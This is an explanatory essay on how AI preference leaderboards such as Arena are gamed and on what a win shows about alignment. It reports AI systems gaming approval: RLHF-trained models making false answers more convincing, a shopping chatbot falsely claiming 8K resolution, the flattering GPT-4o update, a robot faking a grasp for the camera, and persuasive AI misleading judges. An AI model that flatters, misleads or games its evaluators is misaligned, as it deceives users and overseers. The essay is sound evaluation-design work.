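The published rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or exclude the earlier votes from the score. Suppose a model gained 20 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes. After 2,000 fresh votes, its score is still about seven points too high if Arena keeps the old ones, but dropping them removes that error. Arena can do this. In July 2026, without giving a reason, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

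As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. Developers can also withdraw an unreleased model, but a public model must stay in testing until Arena publishes its score. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

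*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one, a public list of retired models. It has not agreed to publish every private score, to cap the number of private versions (the paper suggested three at a time), or to retire equal shares of open and proprietary models. The fifth recommendation was fairer sampling. Arena says in its policy that public models' chances of appearing are "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience.

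### Entering a version tuned for voters

Private testing matters more when the high-scoring version isn't the one people can use. Meta's announcement *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025) offered a model called Llama 4 Maverick for download. It also said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place, but that version was not the model people could download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently outside LMArena. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. It said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was customised to optimise for human preference. By 12 April the downloadable version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).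 The Decoder warned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place gap between the two versions may exaggerate the difference in quality.

The released battles showed longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two versions and found that the experimental one was wordier, more enthusiastic and more complimentary, and used more bold type.

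Meta did not deny that the versions differed, and its spokesperson, quoted by AiNews, described the tested model as "a chat optimized version we experimented with". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up.

The score appeared among Maverick's selling points, where most readers would take it as a fact about the model on offer, even though Meta's announcement did use the word "experimental". That placement is the problem, since there is nothing wrong with tuning a chatbot for conversation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the test results for the released versions. The private scores were never published, so it is unclear how much of the score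 came from tuning and how much from picking the luckiest of 27 versions.

In response to this episode, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. They must also keep the released model available for at least 30 days. But the policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, and the written confirmation offers little protection if nobody checks it.

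The organiser can check whether the released version matches the tested one by entering both in the contest under anonymous names and having judges compare them directly. If the tested version is 100 Elo points better, about 100 decisive votes are enough to detect the difference. If the model is downloadable, the organiser can compare the files instead.

The model's instructions also have to match the ones customers get. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers to choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A system prompt can make answers longer or friendlier without changing the model, and customers who connect to the model directly may not get the same prompt. By October, the line allowing this was no longer in the policy. An organiser who allows system prompts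 should publish them next to the score.

### Appealing to taste through length, formatting and tone

A developer who enters an honest version can still train it to write in ways that voters like. Findeis and colleagues measured which traits went with winning votes on Chatbot Arena. For each pair of answers, an AI model decided which one had more of a given trait, such as confidence. The researchers then combined how often answers differed in the trait and how often voters chose the answer with more of it into a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the vote. For example, if answers differ in a trait in 80% of pairs, and voters choose the answer with more of it in 60% of those pairs, the number is 0.16.

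| Trait | Link with winning votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Wordier | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

An answer's formatting predicted votes better than its accuracy did. This doesn't show that voters care more about formatting than accuracy, because both answers are often correct, which lowers the figure for accuracy, and the AI model may have missed some errors. But a developer reading this table would learn that adding headings and sounding sure are promising ways to gain votes, and much easier than making a model more accurate.

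Experts also tend to favor wordier answers, though less than non-experts do. In the MultiPref collection, the link between wordiness and preference was 0.30 and 0.32 for two groups of expert judgments, 0.37 for both groups of non-expert judgments, and 0.38 for an AI judge.

LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction called style control in August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, it adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

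log odds that the left answer wins = (left score − right score) + w × length difference + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists

length difference = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Dividing by the total length makes 500 words against 520 count as almost no difference, while 20 against 40 counts as a large one. The software estimates w and the scores together from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from a model's score because each model's answers vary in length, so it can compare how often the same model wins with the longer answer and with the shorter one.

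In an invented example, chatbot A always writes 600 words, B always writes 200, and A wins 55% of their battles. The difference in length, divided by the total length, is 400 / 800 = 0.5. If w, fitted to all the votes, is 0.4, length adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to A's log odds of winning. A's 55% win rate also corresponds to log odds of about 0.2, so length accounts for A's entire lead. The ordinary ranking would put A 35 points ahead, while style control would rank the two equal.

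On the real leaderboard, the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell from second to fifth under the same correction. Li and colleagues found that length mattered much more than the other three features.

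Fifth place is still far above the downloadable version's 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, but the correction also misses many aspects of style. None of its four original terms covers enthusiasm, compliments or emoji, and a developer who knows the terms can exploit features they leave out. Whether judges can resist flattery and persuasion matters even more for claims about alignment. An organiser can add terms, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long each answer took to load. The terms also have to suit the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects on its leaderboard for AI search, and it returned to the uncorrected ranking for that leaderboard while it studied them.

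More fundamentally, style control doesn't distinguish styles that help the reader from styles that don't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality, for example when a model works through a problem step by step. If an answer is longer because it explains more, the correction takes away points it deserved. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so a voter who prefers them isn't making a mistake. The corrected ranking estimates how models would rank if all answers had the same length and layout, but in real use they don't. It seems best to publish both the corrected and uncorrected rankings and treat a large difference between them as a reason to read some of the answers.

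To test whether formatting makes an answer more useful, an organiser could show a random half of the judges a plain version and the other half a heavily formatted version with the same content. Other people would then each use one version for a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet or choosing a phone contract. If the formatted version wins more votes but people do the task no better with it, the formatting has raised the score without making the answer more useful. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but votes alone would measure only a style's popularity.

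### Casting false votes

People can also vote dishonestly on an open leaderboard to help or harm a particular model. The handful of votes whose removal could have changed the leader of the Arena dataset were real votes, found by searching the data afterward. An outsider can't delete those votes and can only add new ones, and changing the leader that way takes many more votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rigged votes it takes to raise a model's rank. For the simplest kind of rigging, it cites an estimate by Huang and colleagues (not the Huang who studied the removal of votes) that raising a low-ranked model by one place takes over 10,000 votes, and a high-ranked one over 20,000. Min and colleagues found a more efficient method that could improve a model's rank with only hundreds. They ran their tests on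 a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid contaminating the real one. They warned Arena about the weakness in September 2024.

Whether a defence works depends on how many votes a cheater needs. A daily limit on votes from each internet address makes it hard to produce 10,000 votes, but somebody who needs only a few hundred can probably get around it. Min and colleagues tested several other defences and concluded that stronger ones were still necessary.

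Hiding the models' names is the most basic protection, since a dishonest voter has to know which answer to favour. In July 2025 Arena strengthened the software that finds conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity. It discards these conversations, which made up less than 4% of votes. It also limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has discarded all votes from people whose voting pattern looks statistically abnormal. These filters catch careless voters as well as dishonest ones, but the founders' original test was weak even against people who weren't trying to avoid detection.

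Neither Min and colleagues nor Arena's changelog describes a confirmed case of anyone rigging the live ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful rigging would look like ordinary voting. The incentive to rig it has also grown with the leaderboard's commercial importance.

A contest with recruited judges mostly avoids the problem, since the organiser knows who the judges are and decides what they see. A judge may still have ties to an entrant or learn which entry is whose. Open sites can get some of this protection by having paid judges decide a few hundred battles among the leading models. If the paid judges and the public disagree sharply about one model, the organiser should look at who voted for it.

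### Rules that make gaming harder

The most useful rule is to separate practice from the contest. Developers could test as many versions as the organiser can handle, then name one, and only votes cast after that would count. This removes all of the gain that comes from luck. BASALT did something similar in 2021 by keeping its public leaderboard separate from the final. A permanent leaderboard can get the same result by discarding all votes from before a model's release, though a precise score then takes longer.

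Limiting submissions reduces the remaining advantage of choosing among more candidates. Three versions is a sensible limit because it leaves little room for selection. The limit should cover every version tested before a release, not only those tested at the same time, because a company that tests three a month for nine months has still tested 27. A parent company and its subsidiaries should share one limit.

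Publishing every score is more contentious. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that letting developers choose which results to reveal has no scientific justification. But developers may have commercial reasons to keep unfinished models secret, and some would stop testing if every weak prototype became public. A compromise is to wait until a developer releases one version, then publish the scores of all the versions it tested without describing the others. Readers could then see whether a score of 1417 came from a single attempt or was the best of 27.

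If the organiser writes the items, it should keep them secret until every entry is final. This is harder when companies run their own models, because they must receive each item to answer it. The organiser can run the entries on its own computers, as BASALT did, or use each item in only one contest. BASALT's 11 published test worlds are convenient for research, but a new contest with prizes would need new ones.

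The organiser should also check, a few weeks later, that the released product matches the model judges saw, including its system prompt and settings. An entry that doesn't match should lose its place. The organiser should announce this as prominently as the original result, because most people who read in April 2025 that Llama 4 had come second probably never heard that the released version came 32nd.

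Someone outside the organisation should check all this. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard using its published code and votes. These are enough to repeat the calculation, but they don't show how many private versions a company tested, which votes the filters removed or how often each model appeared. The researchers at Cohere, itself a competitor, had to collect battles from the live site to find out.

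The need for an audit increases with the money involved. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Arena has customers among the entrants. An auditor with no such customers could inspect the complete records under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of private tests per company, the share of votes removed for each model, and any change in score after release. It could also repeat Cohere's experiment every few months by entering the same model twice under different names. If the two copies' scores differ by more than their intervals allow, the organiser's stated uncertainty is wrong.

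## What a win can show about alignment

An auditor can establish that a ranking reflects honest votes on the model customers get, but that doesn't show that the winner is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend and would endorse. A judge may prefer an answer because it is right or because it sounds right, and the vote doesn't show which.

A developer who announces a win could be making any of four claims, and each needs an assumption that the earlier ones don't.

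| Claim | Extra assumption | A test of it |
|---|---|---|
| These judges preferred this system's outputs | The votes are genuine, and there are enough of them | Repeat the contest with new judges |
| The system serves what people intend | People still like the output once they know how it turned out | Ask them again after they have used it |
| The system is honest where judges can't check | It doesn't gain votes from errors that judges miss | Use questions whose answers the organiser knows and the judges don't |
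| The system behaves well outside the contest | It acts the same way with other users, higher stakes and no judge | Examine ordinary use and search for rare failures |

Suppose a chatbot wins a financial advice contest. The votes support the first claim. If people who chose a loan on its advice are still satisfied a year later, that supports the second. To test the third, the organiser could ask the chatbot about a loan with a hidden fee and see whether it mentions the fee or admits that it doesn't know. The fourth depends on cases that the contest may never include, such as a desperate person talking to the chatbot all night about their debts.

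Most leaderboards collect evidence only for the first claim. Jung and colleagues warn that preference voting rewards answers that seem helpful but does little to ensure that they are correct, honest or safe.

### The case for preference as evidence

A win is still some evidence of alignment. A system that ignores instructions or produces useless work will lose most blind comparisons, so a winner is unlikely to fail in these obvious ways.

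People can also recognise what they want more easily than they can specify it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between pairs of video clips. The judging took less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

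A second argument, from Arena's approach, is that the best way to find out whether AI serves people is to measure its effects on real users. The approvals and corrections that Arena's agent leaderboard records are better evidence of usefulness than a stranger's opinion of two answers. Arena currently records these signals only during a session, but because it assigns agents at random, it could also measure their later effects if it followed users for long enough.

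Experiments that trained systems to win approval and then checked their work give a reason to doubt preference votes. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a weaker one in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They conclude from private testing and uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a system does long and consequential tasks. This evidence doesn't establish their conclusion, because those practices would distort the scores even if every voter cared only about accuracy.

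### When approval rises and quality doesn't

The 2017 backflip project also produced an early example of a robot winning approval without doing its task. The simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This did not require any intent to deceive, because training rewarded whatever the judges approved, and they could not tell the difference from that angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth.

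Chatbot developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's verdicts on answers, train a reward model to predict those verdicts, and adjust the chatbot to score highly on that model. If judges tend to miss some kind of error, making it barely lowers the chatbot's score.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. They used programming problems and questions about long stories, all with known answers. In the story task, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a judge had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. Judges of programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. The judges, 35 readers and 10 programmers, didn't know whether an output came from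 the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

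Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a judge was likely to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

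These figures probably overstate what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the study's code cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

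Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the first experiment in the table, with full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward model had learned from general human preferences, so this gain is good evidence for their value. But the researchers didn't repeat the human judging, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

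The original set-up may be unrealistic for training, but it resembles some contests. If a competing AI system can't work out the answer and the judges can't check it, as with a question about a document that neither has read in full, the judges can only vote for the answer that sounds right.

People may also be happy with an answer and unhappy with its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots as shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

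- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on those ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers instead rated the chatbot after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and purchase scores both rose.

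Another AI model simulated the customers in training, which limits what we can conclude about people. But in a follow-up study with real participants, the chatbots trained on later ratings also led to better purchases and more satisfaction.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in real conversations. The study used AI to classify over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or lead the user to act against their own values got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted against their values, often with regret, such as after sending a message Claude had written for them. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't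 know it was false. Waiting for a second verdict therefore helps only if people learn the truth in the meantime.

The ratings covered whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest on 360 artificial prompts didn't much change how common risky answers were. Asking for more than satisfaction may remove the incentive for risky answers without discouraging them.

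### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

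The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

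The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and didn't measure how much the ratings contributed, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But the update would probably have won a contest in which the same users chose the version they preferred. User feedback did help, along with other signs, to reveal the problem within two days of the full release.

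OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. A contest organiser can do the same by asking specialists to write down any concerns about the leading entries, then testing each one before announcing the result.

### Whether judges can resist a strong persuader

An entry can win a vote it doesn't deserve through flattery, but also by arguing well for something false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. AI also raised more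 money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

For a contest, the participants' failure to notice false claims matters more than the size of these shifts. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Asking judges "Was this answer honest?" is therefore a poor test of honesty unless the judges can check the facts.

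The AI's main advantage was how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI match the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it argued. Organisers could similarly limit answer length. Style control can adjust the votes for length afterwards, but it can't give judges the time they needed to check a long list of claims. However, participants felt they learned less from the shorter answers.

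Knowing more about an issue seems to reduce the AI's persuasive advantage only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less, so choosing well-informed judges won't remove that advantage.

The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and most policy questions have no correct answer. The experiment therefore shows only that an entry trained to win votes might talk judges into mistakes without their noticing, not that contest entries routinely do so. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a verdict given months later should depend less on how well an entry argued.

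### Why average preference hides rare failures

Rare failures barely change an entry's average win rate, even when judges recognise every one. Suppose an entry wins 60% of its votes, then develops a fault that makes it give dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. If it loses every one of those votes, its win rate falls to 59.94% and its score drops by about 0.4 Elo points. An organiser would need over 5 million decisive votes to detect the change reliably.

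That fault would still affect many people. OpenAI said in its first announcement about the GPT-4o update that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault in one of every 1,000 conversations would occur 500,000 times a week.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. Serious problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A contest full of programming questions would include few such conversations, and voters in them might approve of the bad answer anyway.

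Organisers therefore have to search for severe failures separately. Finding no failures in a small search proves little. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit, calculated as 3 divided by 3,000). Testing mostly risky situations finds failures sooner, but organisers must then weight the results by how common those situations are to estimate the overall rate. If an entry fails in 1% of conversations about debt, and these make up 2% of real use, they contribute one failure in every 5,000 conversations overall. Organisers should publish both figures, because the 1% rate is the one that applies to people asking about debt.

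Organizers should set a limit on severe failures in advance and bar any entry that exceeds it from winning. If these failures were averaged into the preference score, a friendlier tone could make up for them. The report should give the number of tests, the number of failures and the result for the worst-affected group.

### Designs that support stronger claims

To test honesty, the organiser needs some items with known answers that judges can't easily work out. Planted errors, like the damaged phrases in the translation checks, show whether judges are alert, but an entry's own errors may be harder to spot, particularly if the entry was trained on human approval. The organiser should also measure how often judges catch each entry's own errors.

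Those detection rates help to correct the results on ordinary items, where nobody knows the right answer:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is how often judges flag a correct answer as wrong. Suppose judges flag 14% of an entry's answers, catch 50% of errors and have a false alarm rate of 10%. The true error rate is then (14 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 10%. If this entry's errors are unusually convincing and judges catch only 30% of them, the same 14% implies an error rate of (14 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 20%. An organiser who measured the detection rate on an entry with more obvious errors would therefore underestimate this entry's error rate by half. The formula also becomes unreliable when judges flag wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones.

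Judges also need time and tools. The organiser could randomly give some judges three minutes and others half an hour with a search engine or a way to run code. If an entry's lead shrinks in the second group, the entry probably benefited from mistakes that hurried judges missed.

Judges can't reliably use an entry's own explanation to tell whether the entry is correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when an AI argued that the answer was right, and 47% when it argued both for and against the answer. The results suggest that judges should see the best case against each answer, but each condition had only 25 participants, and the differences could be due to chance.

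Delayed verdicts suit tasks with consequences, such as choosing a product or fixing a program. The organiser should keep the first verdict, ask again on a fixed date and tell people any relevant facts they haven't discovered. Some people won't return, although about 69% of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments returned after several months. Luck also affects outcomes, because a used car bought on good advice can still break down. Random assignment evens out luck between competitors on average, provided enough people take part. Simulating the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did, is faster but depends on how realistic the simulation is.

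Judges should answer questions about harm and honesty separately from giving their overall preference, as they did for harm in BASALT. For a chatbot, the organiser could ask judges whether following the advice might hurt someone other than the user, because the user has little reason to mark an answer down for that. People with different values may disagree about what counts as harm, so the organiser should publish how the judges' answers were split as well as the average.

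### From a claim to a result that would refute it

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in a public vote on travel insurance questions, and A's developer wants to claim that A also misleads fewer people. That claim is about honesty when people can't easily check the answers, which the vote didn't test.

1. The organiser collects 200 questions about real policies, including some where an exclusion is hidden deep in the text. Two insurance specialists answer each one separately, without a time limit, and the organiser drops any question on which they disagree.
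2. The organiser recruits 1,360 people and randomly gives each of them one question and one chatbot's answer, without naming the chatbot. Each person has ten minutes with the policy to decide whether the answer is right, and then rates it.
3. Each person sees the specialists' answer and the relevant clause, and rates the chatbot's answer again.
4. The organiser counts how many people in each group accepted a wrong answer. People who rejected a right answer are counted separately, because a chatbot that nobody believes isn't much use either.

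With 680 people per chatbot, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. It needs somewhat more people if a few difficult questions account for most of the mistakes. Paying all the participants $15 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost about $5,100.

The organiser writes down the rule before collecting any data. If the whole 95% interval for A's rate minus B's is below zero, the result supports the claim. If the interval is entirely above zero, the result refutes it. If the interval includes zero, the question remains open.

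Suppose A is wrong on 20% of the questions and people accept 70% of its wrong answers, while B is wrong on 30% and people accept 30% of its wrong answers. A is more accurate, but it has misled 14% of its readers and B has misled 9%. The gap is five points, with an interval from about 1.6 to 8.4, so the claim that A misleads fewer people is false for these questions and readers. A may still get the higher first ratings, and its win in the public vote stands, but the developer can't use that win to support the claim.
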